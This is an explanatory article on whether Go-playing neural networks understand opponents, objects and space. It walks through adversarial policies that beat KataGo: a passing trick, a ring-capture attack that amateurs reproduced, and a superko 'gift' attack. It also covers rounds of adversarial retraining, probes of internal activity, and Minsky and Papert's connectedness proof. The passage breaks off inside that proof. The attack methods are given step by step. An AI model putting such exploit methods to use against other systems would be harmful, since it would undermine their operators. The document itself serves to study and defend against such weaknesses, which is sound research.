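# Do game-playing neural networks understand opponents, objects and space as humans do?

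## What are these networks, and what would count as understanding?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers using examples or the results of games. Neural networks now play Go and chess better than any human, match or beat people at many video games, and name the objects in photographs. Researchers disagree about what these results imply. A network may score well because it understands the game and the things in it, or because it has learned patterns that happen to give the right answer in most positions. It can be hard to tell which until an unusual case comes up.

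KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, won a three-game match against it in July 2026, but he had a handicap of two extra stones, according to the Korean sports daily 일간스포츠 (2026), in *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승*. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it succeeded. An expert player on the team analyzed one of the wins. Before move 10, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%. Then, over more than a hundred moves, the other program slowly surrounded a large group of KataGo's stones. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved them and won by a huge margin, with moves that the expert thought a person who had played for a few months might find. It played elsewhere and lost both the stones and the game.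 On a public server, the winning program ranked at about the level of a novice.

### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points where the lines of a 19-by-19 grid cross. A stone stays where it is until the opponent captures it. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines, not diagonally, form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes all its stones off the board.

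Suppose a white stone is on C3 and black stones are on B3, C2 and C4. The white stone has one liberty, D3, and Black can capture it by playing there. If White plays D3 first, the two white stones form a group with liberties at D2, D4 and E3, and Black needs at least three more moves to capture it.

A group is permanently safe once it encloses two separate empty points, which players call eyes. Most rule sets forbid a move that leaves one's own stone without a liberty, unless the move captures something. An attacker who has filled all of a group's outside liberties can play into a single eye, because that stone takes the last liberty and captures the group. To capture a group with two eyes, the attacker would have to fill both at once. A group is alive if it can make two eyes or connect to a group that has them. Otherwise it is normally dead, even while its stones are still on the board.

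A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the rules that Go programs commonly use, each side then counts the points it occupies or surrounds. One more rule keeps games from going on forever: no move may recreate an earlier position of the board. Without it, two players could capture and recapture the same point endlessly. Most rule sets include some version of this ban, known as superko, as Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

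The black stones that KataGo lost formed a large closed ring, called a cyclic group. The same rules apply to rings as to other groups, so a liberty inside the ring counts the same as one outside.

### How an AlphaZero-style program works

A game of Go lasts about 150 moves with about 250 choices at each, which makes a tree of roughly 10^360 positions, far too many to list. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes how AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the professional Lee Sedol in 2016, searched only a tiny part of this tree. One network suggested moves to consider, and another estimated the chance of winning. The first network learned to imitate strong human players from about 30 million of their moves. DeepMind then improved a copy of it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The second network learned to estimate winning chances from games that the improved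 copy played against itself.

AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, dropped the human games. It has one network with two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here s is the position on the board, p is a list that gives each possible move a probability, and v is the expected result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. The part that produces p is the policy network and the part that produces v is the value network, although in practice they share most of their layers. The size of a win does not affect v. It did not affect AlphaGo's choice of moves either. In an example from Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, AlphaGo would choose a 90% chance of winning by two stones over an 85% chance of winning by fifty.

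Before each move the program looks ahead with a tree search. It starts from the current position, follows moves it has already examined, adds one new position at the end of the line and runs the network on it. One such step is a visit. At every fork where the program itself is to move, it follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · P(c) · √N / (1 + n(c))

This is a slightly simplified version of Wang and colleagues' rule. V(c) is the average of the value estimates so far for positions reached through move c, P(c) is the probability the policy network gives that move, n(c) is the number of times the search has visited it, and N is the total number of visits to all the moves from the same position. The constant α sets how much the search explores. The search therefore favours moves that have led to high value estimates, and it gives a bonus to moves that the policy network rates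 highly but the search has rarely visited.

An example shows how much the policy network matters. With α = 1 and N = 100, a move with a probability of 60% and 59 visits gets a bonus of 0.1, the same as an unvisited move with a probability of 1%. An unvisited move with a probability of 0.01% would get that bonus only when N reached a million.

At forks where the opponent is to move, the rule is reversed and picks the reply that looks worst for the program. These replies come from the program's own network with the roles switched. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as the agent modelling the opponent with its own policy. When the visits run out, the program generally plays the move with the most visits.

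Search greatly increases playing strength. Without it, the 2022 version of KataGo plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. Wang and colleagues estimate that 128 visits per move are enough to make it superhuman, and it had 1,600 in the lost game described above.

Training starts from random numbers. The program plays against itself, with search choosing the moves for both sides, and stores each position together with the search's distribution over moves, π, and the final result, z. It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

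(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The second pulls the move probabilities towards those produced by the search, and the third keeps the network's adjustable numbers, θ, from growing too large. The loop works because search improves on the raw network. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains that the new games are slightly better than the ones already in the training data, so there is always something to learn from. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then a world-champion program, after four hours on thousands of specialised chips. The 2022 KataGo network was trained on about 57 million self-play games. However many such games a program plays, nearly all the positions in them arise from its own style of play.

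One design, the convolutional network, passes the board or image through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers for every point from a small patch around it, using the same calculation everywhere. The patch is often three points by three, in which case information travels one point per layer, and a stone ten lines away can affect a point only after ten layers. Silver and colleagues considered this a good match for Go, whose rules are the same all over the board and define liberties through neighbouring points. They thought it suited chess less well, since a queen can cross the whole board in one move. KataGo adds a shortcut called global pooling, which gives every point a summary of the entire board.

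A vision transformer also cuts its input into patches, but in every layer each patch can draw information directly from every other patch. For each patch, the network computes how much weight to give the others and combines their information accordingly, an operation known as attention. Opposite corners of the board can thus affect each other in a single layer. However, the design has little built-in preference for neighbours, so the network must learn from data that nearby points tend to matter to each other. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer and trained the first Go program of this design to reach professional level. Because the two designs play the same game after the same kind of training, researchers can investigate which errors come from the design.

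### Performance and competence

Performance is how well a system does on a given set of cases, while competence is the underlying capacity. Performance can be evidence of competence, but it can also make a system seem more or less competent than it is. A pupil who has memorised last year's exam answers performs well on that exam without much competence in the subject. A strong chess player with a fever may play badly without being any less competent.

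The answer then depends on which cases are considered. Tseng and colleagues separate average-case performance, where Go programs are far ahead of people, from worst-case performance, where an opponent seeks out positions the program handles badly. A win rate against ordinary opponents measures average-case performance, so it can stay high even when worst-case performance is very poor.

Whether KataGo understands a position may well also have one answer for the network and another for the whole program. The network alone plays differently from KataGo with a thousand visits per move, although both use the same adjustable numbers. If extra visits repair an error, the network's quick judgement was wrong but the program had the means to correct it. If the error remains, the problem isn't limited to the network's quick judgement.

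### Three tests for understanding

Philosophers have rival theories of what understanding is, but people who argue about particular networks mostly appeal to three kinds of evidence.

One test is transfer, which changes the cases while keeping the structure that a human would say matters, and checks whether the skill survives. The hard part is choosing a change that training did not already cover. A Go position turned by 90 degrees is the same position for every purpose of the game, but success on turned boards would prove little about AlphaGo, because DeepMind had trained it on all eight rotations and reflections of each position. The change can also be too large. A network trained for chess by AlphaZero's method cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, but that should not count as a failed transfer test, since hardly any of the structure of chess carries over. Most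 disputes about transfer involve changes between these two extremes, and they tend to be about whether the change really left the task intact.

Another approach is to examine the network's internal activity. A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read some quantity, such as the number of liberties a group has, from that activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not use it. Researchers therefore also change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* reports an intervention of this kind on Leela Zero, another Go program of the AlphaZero type. By examining the network's weights, the researchers found that it stores information about the pass move along the top edge of its internal picture of the board. They used this finding to double the probability that the network gave to passing.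 This is good evidence that the network uses the stored information, though it concerns only the pass move. A more ambitious aim is to find a world model, an internal representation of the whole situation and how it changes.

The third kind of evidence is whether the knowledge can serve a new purpose. A Go player who knows why a group is dead can explain it to a beginner, set a puzzle about it, or help a partner who has misread the position. AlphaZero's network cannot do any of these things, because it outputs only move probabilities and an expected result. Its failure may therefore reflect the outputs its designers chose as much as what the network contains. Reusing the training method for a new problem does not count as this kind of evidence. DeepMind has applied AlphaGo's method to chip layout and matrix multiplication, with real gains by Dean's account, but those systems did not draw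 on what a trained Go network had learned about Go.

The tests can give conflicting results. A network might hold an accurate count of liberties and use it in ordinary positions, but still make mistakes when a group has an unusual shape. It would then pass the test of internal evidence but fail the test of transfer.

### Opponents, objects and space

Understanding an opponent means treating them as an agent whose aims, knowledge and weaknesses may differ from one's own, and revising that picture as the game goes on. For example, if a Go player's opponent spends fifty moves building up stones around a group that looks settled, the player can ask what those moves are for and check the group again.

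An object is something that stays the same thing when its position, angle or lighting changes. In the video game Pong, the paddle is whatever the player moves to hit the ball. A player who understands this will still use the paddle if someone shifts it a few pixels towards the middle of the screen, even though every image is now slightly different from the ones the player practised on.

Understanding space means keeping track of relations such as connected and separate, inside and outside, near and far, wherever they occur and at any scale. In Go, for example, removing one stone from the middle of a long chain may split it into two groups, each with its own liberties, so a single point can decide whether stones at opposite ends of the board live or die together.

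## How do amateurs beat superhuman Go programs?

The program that beat KataGo started from random numbers, as KataGo had, but Wang and colleagues trained it on games against copies of KataGo instead of games against itself. Researchers call the attacking program the adversary and its target the victim. The copies of KataGo did not learn from these games, and the adversary learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

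The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. It could not see the numbers inside KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position, as anyone who downloads KataGo can, and its tree search used this to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started out playing at random and would have lost every game to a superhuman opponent, so the team first trained it against an early version from KataGo's public training history. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, they switched to a later version or let KataGo search more before each move.

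### The passing trick

The first adversary this process produced won by getting the game to end early. It builds a solid territory in one corner and scatters loose stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo surrounds. KataGo could capture these stones, but it passes instead, and the game ends when the adversary passes too. Under the scoring rules of these games, an empty area counts for a player only if it borders that player's stones alone. The adversary therefore gets full credit for its corner, while KataGo gets no points for any of its much larger areas that still contain a loose adversary stone.

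This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's network playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo. In each of 250 games that the team examined closely, the network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its final move. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points. It lost nearly all of these games, by an average of 86 points.

KataGo lost under scoring rules that its network receives as input and had trained on at least as often as any other set. A Go player might object that KataGo had won easily by human custom, since people don't bother to capture hopeless stones. When both players have passed, they agree on which stones are dead and take them off the board. However, Wang and colleagues had switched off the settings that make KataGo follow this custom.

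The passing trick is the weaker of the team's two results because a little search defeats it. KataGo no longer lost this way when it used 32 or more visits per move. The network's evaluation without search was badly wrong, but the full program could correct it by searching.

The team also wrote a patch that bars KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own secure territory. The passing adversary lost every game against the patched version. However, the patch can force KataGo to make a losing move. Sometimes two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses stones. Both players should then leave the area alone, but a program that may not pass can run out of other moves and have to play there.

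### Capturing the ring

The team repeated the training against the patched KataGo, and the adversary learned the attack on cyclic groups. This took about 14% as much computing as had gone into training KataGo. The attack works just as well against the ordinary version.

Partway through training, the adversary was beating KataGo without search by steering it into large groups with few liberties. Around these groups it left many single stones that KataGo could capture immediately. KataGo often lost by filling one of a group's last two liberties to connect it to another group, which let the adversary capture both. Only some of the groups were rings, and the method failed almost completely against KataGo with search. Later the adversary settled on rings, and towards the end of training it began to beat KataGo with search as well.

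People can carry out this attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, learned it by studying the adversary's games. He then used it as White against KataGo with 100,000 visits per move, a setting at which even top professionals normally lose.

Pelrine began by placing a small group of stones for KataGo to surround, and he had it ready by move 36. To most players such a group would look like a failed invasion. Surrounding it is normally good play, but the surrounding stones form a loop. By move 95 KataGo had made no mistakes, but Pelrine had reached a position in which its best move was to fill the remaining gap in the loop.

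Pelrine then built a wall around the outside of the ring, completing the wall by move 122. The ring now lay between two sets of white stones, and its only liberties were the empty points separating it from them. Pelrine had to make the capture certain before KataGo defended. A defence is usually easy to find, because the small group inside the ring has few liberties and the ring's owner can capture it to gain room to live. KataGo played elsewhere. By move 210 its stones could no longer escape, and it resigned. The attacker must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game, which is one reason the attack takes some skill.

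The adversary's games follow the same course. In the game that KataGo could have saved until move 189, the adversary began building a square of four stones on move 20. The stones looked dead, but from move 74 the adversary used them as the inside of the trap. It played poorly elsewhere, which may have helped. The team suspects that KataGo ignores moves near the ring because it is already so strong there.

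KataGo's own estimates of its chance of winning give almost no warning of the capture. They stay above 99% for most of a typical game and often drop sharply only one move before the capture. In one of Pelrine's games against a KataGo bot on a public server, the bot's ring could no longer be saved at move 189, but the bot did not resign until move 237.

### How much search helps

The adversary, which used 600 visits per move, won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096, well beyond what KataGo needs to beat any human. It won 82% of 50 games when KataGo had a million visits, and 72% of 50 when it had ten million. With only 50 games, the true win rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so search on this scale is not a practical defence.

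More search improves KataGo's play in these positions. Pelrine took ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. In each, he picked the last position from which KataGo could still have won. Given 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten.

The final version of the adversary had trained against KataGo with more search, and its traps took longer to play out. In the games that the earlier version won, the fatal mistake came on average 6.4 moves before the capture. In games that the final version won against KataGo with ten million visits, it came 8.4 moves before, so a search had to look further ahead to find the mistake. The team also took five games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and returned to the last position in each where it could still have won. Given a billion visits to choose a move, KataGo chose a losing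 one in all five.

This error affects the whole program, unlike the passing error. The network guides the search, so if it wrongly rates a ring as safe, the search may never give enough visits to the moves that would show the danger.

### Who beats whom

An author who was a novice at Go played against the adversary and won by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The adversary was at some disadvantage because its search used KataGo's network to predict the human's replies. The team doubts that better predictions would have helped it much, since the attack often fails even against other versions of KataGo.

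A novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice, as in rock-paper-scissors. If the adversary beat KataGo by being the better Go player, it would also beat the novice.

The attack also works on other programs, though the adversary rarely beat them without retraining. It won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo, a similar program. That is only thirteen wins, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the adversary was choosing its moves as if it were playing KataGo.

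Pelrine adapted much better than the adversary did. He beat Leela Zero with 100,000 visits per move. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo that the team had not helped make. He then gave the bot a head start of three stones, then five, then nine, and won each time. A professional given nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent.

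Other players have since used the attack against several more programs, including FineArt, made by the Chinese company Tencent. A post in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* mentions a successful attempt by a player ranked 5 kyu, an ordinary club-level amateur. Pelrine learned a general strategy that he could explain and adjust. The human wins rule out the possibility that the adversary succeeded by exploiting some obscure pattern of stones, similar to the tiny changes to an image that no person would notice but that can make an image classifier fail. A person could hardly reproduce such a pattern from memory against a different program.

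### Two attempts at retraining

David Wu, KataGo's creator, began to train it against the attack in December 2022. He made about 0.08% of its self-play games start from positions with a cyclic group already on the board, instead of from the usual opening. He spent hours choosing examples in pairs or sets, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties, so that the network would have to learn what made the difference. He later raised the share of these games to a few tenths of a percent.

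Two months in, Wu commented on the post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that the network's predictions had shifted dramatically in many of these positions and were still improving. After five months, the original adversary won about 6% of its games against the network without search, and none of 50 games when the network had 32 visits per move.

Wu did not think this had solved the problem. Posting as lightvector in the thread about Pelrine's wins, he explained that most of the improvement was in positions close to the final capture. An attacker could probably still win by making the capture inevitable many moves in advance. The network would need more rounds of training before the improvement extended to those earlier positions.

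Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the retrained network. The adversary soon began winning again, still by capturing rings, though in a slightly different way. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that won 65% of games against a later network, from December 2023, at 4,096 visits. Wu added positions from that attack to KataGo's training, and Tseng's team trained another adversary against the May 2024 network. The new attack used a longer and larger ring and won 56% of games even at 65,536 visits.

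Their second, more thorough defence started from the 2022 KataGo. They trained the victim until it reliably beat the current adversary, then trained the adversary until it won again or used up its computing budget, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The victim learned quickly and kept beating the adversaries of earlier rounds. Yet the last adversary, trained with about a quarter of the computing used for the whole defence, won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits.

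| Version of KataGo | Training against ring attacks | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | none | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 5 months of seeded positions | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1 year of seeded positions | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years of seeded positions | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
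| Tseng and colleagues' version | nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |

Every version of KataGo in the table was vulnerable to an adversary trained specifically against it. Each row involves a different adversary, so the figures do not show that KataGo became easier to beat between 2023 and 2024.

The defences made attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh adversary against the nine-round version, starting from an early stage of the original adversary's training, before that adversary had come to rely on rings. This training used less than 5% of the computing used for the defence. The new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The nine-round version had also become weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the 2022 KataGo it was developed from.

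Training a program to stop a known attack takes relatively little computing. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the victims. But each new attack succeeded by changing the size or position of the ring, or the shape of the stones inside it. To a human player these differences are slight, and every version is about equally easy to defend against.

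### Newer networks and the Shin match

The project's website, KataGo, lists a series of stronger networks since the one of May 2024, and in August 2026 the project switched its self-play to transformer networks. Nobody appears to have published a comparable attack on any of these newer networks, so it is unclear how well they would withstand one. Using transformers does not guarantee that they would, since the vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained also lost to a ring attack. In an undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu counts circular groups among the things that Go programs still struggle with.

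Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo in a different way in July 2026, when he lost the first game badly and then won the next two. Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's report on the second game. He had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. In the second game, he chose a long, complicated opening that settled a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. He then tried to protect his lead and won by 4.5 points. He won the last game by 11.5 points, according to *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (천, 2026).

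If the handicap really was worth 17 points, KataGo outplayed the best human in both of the games it lost, making up about 12 points in the second game and five or six in the third. Neither report mentions a captured ring, and in the second game Shin planned to hold on to his early lead rather than trap a large group. The match is evidence about KataGo's strength in ordinary play, where the top-ranked human needed a two-stone handicap. Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin, had given a KataGo bot a nine-stone handicap.

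### Is it just one bug?

One could see all this as a single fault that KataGo's developers haven't yet fixed. Most of the reliable attacks involve a ring of stones, called a cyclic group, as Wu pointed out in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about Tseng and colleagues' work. Two of the attacks in the post look quite different from the original, but he noted that both still depend on a cyclic group. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training of this kind would make KataGo impractical to exploit.

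A programmer who finds an ordinary bug can correct the faulty lines, and the program then behaves properly in every case they cover. Nobody knows how to do that for a network's evaluation of rings. Wu could only supply examples, and the network learned to handle similar positions without learning the general rule. The passing trick was an ordinary bug in the sense that a few lines of code stopped it, but those lines overrode the network, which still evaluated the positions wrongly.

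Go networks also get simple things wrong that don't involve rings. In a ladder, often the first tactic that beginners learn, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and the outcome depends on whether the group runs into friendly stones or the edge. Networks of this type often misjudge ladders, even with thousands of visits per move. KataGo copes because Wu wrote separate code that works out the outcome and feeds it to the network. He did the same for counting liberties. Tseng and colleagues' adversaries also found a way to win without a ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

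Wang and colleagues constructed another case by hand. Black has several separate columns of stones and can win by connecting them all, which traps a large white group. Whenever White plays into a gap between two columns, Black must close that gap at once. If White plays elsewhere, Black can close any gap. A beginner could follow this rule, but when KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 40% of the games. This failure doesn't involve rings, though the position would never come up in a real game and so is little evidence of KataGo's practical strength.

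More training may eventually make the ring attack impractical, but KataGo has been learning to defend against it differently from how people do. Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur can make the right defensive moves almost every time, and that a player who knows the attack can easily explain the defence to a novice. KataGo's May 2024 network had trained on examples of such rings for well over a year but still lost to a ring of a slightly different shape.

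## Why do Go networks misjudge a ring of stones?

In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposes an explanation of what the network learned instead of the general rule about liberties. A convolutional network passes information from neighbour to neighbour, one point per layer, and training adjusts each layer separately.

A network built like this can still count the liberties of a long group. Take a row of black stones with white stones above and below it. At each black stone, the network takes the count from the right, adds any liberties that this stone touches, and passes the new total to the left. A second count runs the same way from left to right. Once both counts have crossed the row, the network has the correct total at every stone. The method also works for a group that branches like a tree, because there is only one route between any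 two stones. But in a ring there are two, so a count can keep going round.

### Counting round a ring

Take a square ring of 16 black stones, five to a side, with six liberties that each touch one stone. Every stone starts with the number of liberties it touches, and each layer carries the counts one stone further in both directions. After t layers, the total at a stone covers that stone and t others on either side, or 2t + 1 stones in all. Since the average stone touches 6/16 of a liberty, the average running total is

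T(t) = (2t + 1) × 6/16

After eight layers the two counts meet on the far side of the ring, and the total is about right. But no signal stops the counts there, so later layers add the same liberties again. If a white stone replaces a black stone that touches no liberty, the other 15 black stones form a bent line, and the counts stop when they reach its ends.

| Layers | Running total, closed ring | Running total, ring cut by a white stone |
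|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 6 | 6 or fewer |
| 16 | about 12 | 6 |
| 32 | about 24 | 6 |

If the white stones around Black's ring have ten liberties, Black will lose the race to capture. But if the network counts 24 liberties for the ring, the ring looks safe.

The arithmetic illustrates a hypothesis, and nobody has found such a calculation in KataGo's network. Wu said he was more than 70% confident that something like this was going on, even if the details were wrong. One reason to doubt the details is that separate code already gives KataGo's network liberty counts, so the error is probably more than a miscount of the liberties on the board. The same double counting could affect other things a network might add up along a group, such as places where the group could make an eye.

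Wu also suggested why training would settle on a faulty method. One way to count a group's liberties is to collect the empty points next to it into a set and count its members. Another is to start at a stone, add up the empty points beside it, move on to the neighbouring stones without turning straight back, and subtract something for points that the group touches from several sides. The set is neater mathematically, but the running sum is easier to compute because it needs no record of which stones it has already visited. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code that follows links from one item to the next but forget to record the visited items, so the code works only until it meets a loop.

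By Wu's estimate, a large ring that isn't already safe for some other reason appears in fewer than 0.1% of games, and among top professionals a notable case occurs only once every few years. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are extremely common, and a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape. The faulty method therefore gives the right answer in nearly every game the network trains on.

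### Cutting the ring

The post questioned whether this explanation was complete, since KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supported his account, because KataGo handles inside liberties when there is no large ring and consistently fails when there is one. He had also edited many of the positions KataGo got wrong. When he cut the ring but left the inner group surrounded, the error went away. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties lay outside it or between the ring and the inner group.

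The researchers who discovered the ring attack made similar comparisons, with smaller changes. In a position from a real game, they changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring. This altered the score by at most one point and didn't affect any group's liberties, which groups were alive or dead, or the best next moves. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two boards completely differently, though a human player would hardly notice the change.

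The team then compared the network's internal activity on the two boards. Each layer of this network has 256 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed over the entire board. The same channels stood out in a position the team had built by hand, and more faintly in one where the ring was safe anyway. They showed nothing unusual when the team changed a stone in a ring that was already broken. They were also the channels that differed most between the original network and a version Wu had trained on rings.

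So the network's activity depends on whether the ring is closed. The comparison doesn't show that these channels cause the error, because the researchers did not test whether altering them changes KataGo's play. They suspected that the error starts in earlier layers, because the retrained network began to differ noticeably from the original at around layers 16 to 22.

In some games KataGo seemed to misjudge even a ring that still had one stone missing. Perhaps the network treats stones as already connected when their owner can easily connect them, which is sensible in most positions. If so, an empty gap might not stop the network from treating the stones as a ring, but an enemy stone in the gap would.

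### A Go program without convolutions

If the problem were that convolutions only process small patches of the board, a vision transformer should avoid it. Wu had said he had no idea how such a test would turn out. Tseng and colleagues ran the test with a 16-layer transformer. They trained it only on games it played against itself, so it could not learn the error from a convolutional program.

FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the project, reports on its page *Vision transformer* that the transformer won two of three games against professionals. It lost after a mistake in a complicated corner opening, and won the rematch after its opponent agreed to avoid that opening. The team estimated that, with 32,768 visits per move, it was about as strong as the best professionals. Even with twice as many visits, it lost 78% of its games to an adversary that was trained against it and captured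 rings. Pelrine also used a ring to beat it. The transformer misjudged rings even on boards as small as 11 by 11. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo and loses to novices, still won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions are not the cause, though they allow that a much deeper transformer might do better. They suspect self-play instead. The experiment rules out the simplest version of Wu's account, in which small patches force the network into the error, but double counting could still be the cause. A transformer could also learn to add up contributions from connected stones, and nothing in its design makes it track which ones it has already counted.

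The network's design still seems to affect how bad the error is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a purely convolutional network with one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Both learned from a million games between strong human players. The team then played 30 games from each of 24 positions in which the original adversary already had a ring to attack. The attack succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. The mixed network also did better on ladders, where a probe read off the right outcome 80% of the time, compared with 59% for the convolutional network.

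However, the adversary in these games was the original one, which had not been trained further against the new network. KataGo's retrained versions had also held off that adversary and then lost to a new one. The mixed network also still judged rings poorly. The researchers had each network predict who would end up owning the stones, with +1 for Black and −1 for White, and measured the average squared error. The error fell from 2.58 to 1.07, but a network that predicted 0 every time, favouring neither player, would have an error of 1.

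In 2024 Wu gave an explanation that depends less on the type of network. Fights over rings vary enormously. The ring may be large or small and may have a big eye, a small one or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled, and the ring may be racing against the stones inside it, the stones outside it or both. Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, but self-play produces them all the time. Lessons from those races do not transfer well to rings, so the network has to learn each kind of ring almost from scratch. An adversary needs to find only one kind that the network misjudges, and it has no reason to look for more. This would explain why retraining KataGo on some rings did not protect it against others.

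### The gift attack

The mistake in which KataGo gives away two stones does not involve rings. Tseng and colleagues found it by training an adversary that had not yet learned to rely on rings. The adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network playing at 512 visits, about eight times the search that the team considers enough for superhuman play.

The attack depends on superko, the ban on recreating an earlier position. Suppose KataGo has a single stone inside the territory of an adversary group that ought to die. KataGo adds a second stone beside the first, and the adversary captures both by playing one stone. Normally KataGo could capture that stone in return, but doing so would recreate the position from before it added its second stone, so superko forbids the move. This gives the adversary time to make a second eye, which saves the group.

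The FAR.AI page *Positional adversarial training* describes one such game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered two stones at move 206, when taking them would have gained the adversary little, and it repeated the offer several times. At move 263 the adversary made an eye in its group at the top of the board, which made further offers dangerous. KataGo gave away two stones there at move 344, and the adversary's group lived. It did the same on the left side at move 366, which lost the game.

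KataGo had trained under superko, and its network receives an input that marks moves the rule forbids. But at the time of the gift, the recapture is still two moves away, so the network would have to foresee the ban. Wu found that the network's raw predictions for these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule. He explained that the shape is fairly common in normal games, but the moves usually come in a different order and the gift does no harm. His best guess is that the network overgeneralised from those cases.

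The gift is in one respect a stranger mistake than the ring, because it would gain KataGo nothing even without superko, as Tseng and colleagues point out. It is also easier to correct, because the damage appears within two or three moves and a deeper search usually finds it. Pelrine copied the gift attack when KataGo used no search, but attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

Both errors involve a habit that is right in almost every game but that a rule occasionally makes wrong. In the gift error, the exception comes from the history of the game rather than the shape of a group, so a defect in how the network traces connections could not explain it.

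### Why doesn't search correct the network?

KataGo can lose a ring of stones even when it has millions of visits per move. In *The weakness of AI Go programs*, Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, argues that this happens because the search relies on the network's judgements but can't feed what it finds back into the network. A human player can read out a fight in one corner, conclude that a group is dead, and see the entire board differently from then on.

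He adds that people can analyze separate fights one at a time. Suppose there are three fights on different parts of the board, each with a fixed sequence of four moves. A person can read each sequence on its own, for a total of 12 moves, and add up the results. A search of the whole board may go through the same moves in up to 34,650 orders.

Cohen overstates the separation, because the search's findings guide its later visits and shape the network during training. But the network does not change within a game, so it will evaluate a ring on move 150 the same way whatever the search found about a similar ring on move 140. Cohen's argument explains well why an error can survive so much search, but we still need something like Wu's account to explain why the network made the error in the first place.

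### What the perceptron theorem proves

The idea that neural networks have trouble with connectedness is much older than Go programs. *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) studied a simple kind of network that classifies pictures by whether they have some property. Each of the network's detectors takes a few points of the picture as input. The network multiplies the detectors' outputs by fixed weights, adds them up, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. The order of such a network is the largest number of points that any one detector takes as input.

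Detectors that each look at only a few points can check some properties that seem to depend on the whole figure. For example, a figure is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes, if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Detectors that look at three points each can check this. But Minsky and Papert proved that no fixed number of points per detector is enough to decide whether a figure is all in one piece.

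Their simplest proof concerns detectors that each cover only a small area. It uses a figure with three long horizontal lines, in which the middle line is joined at each end to either the top or the bottom line. If both joins are to the same line, the remaining line is separate. The figure is in one piece only when one join is to the top line and the other is to the bottom line.

Let S be the machine's total, minus its threshold, when both joins are at the top. The figure is in two pieces, so S must be zero or less. Moving the left join to the bottom changes the total by some amount a, and moving the right join changes it by b. Either move alone puts the figure in one piece, so a correct machine needs

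S + a > 0 and S + b > 0

No detector covers both ends, so making both moves changes the total by exactly a + b. Since S is not positive, b must be positive, so S + a + b > 0. The machine therefore classifies the figure as one piece, even though the top line is separate.

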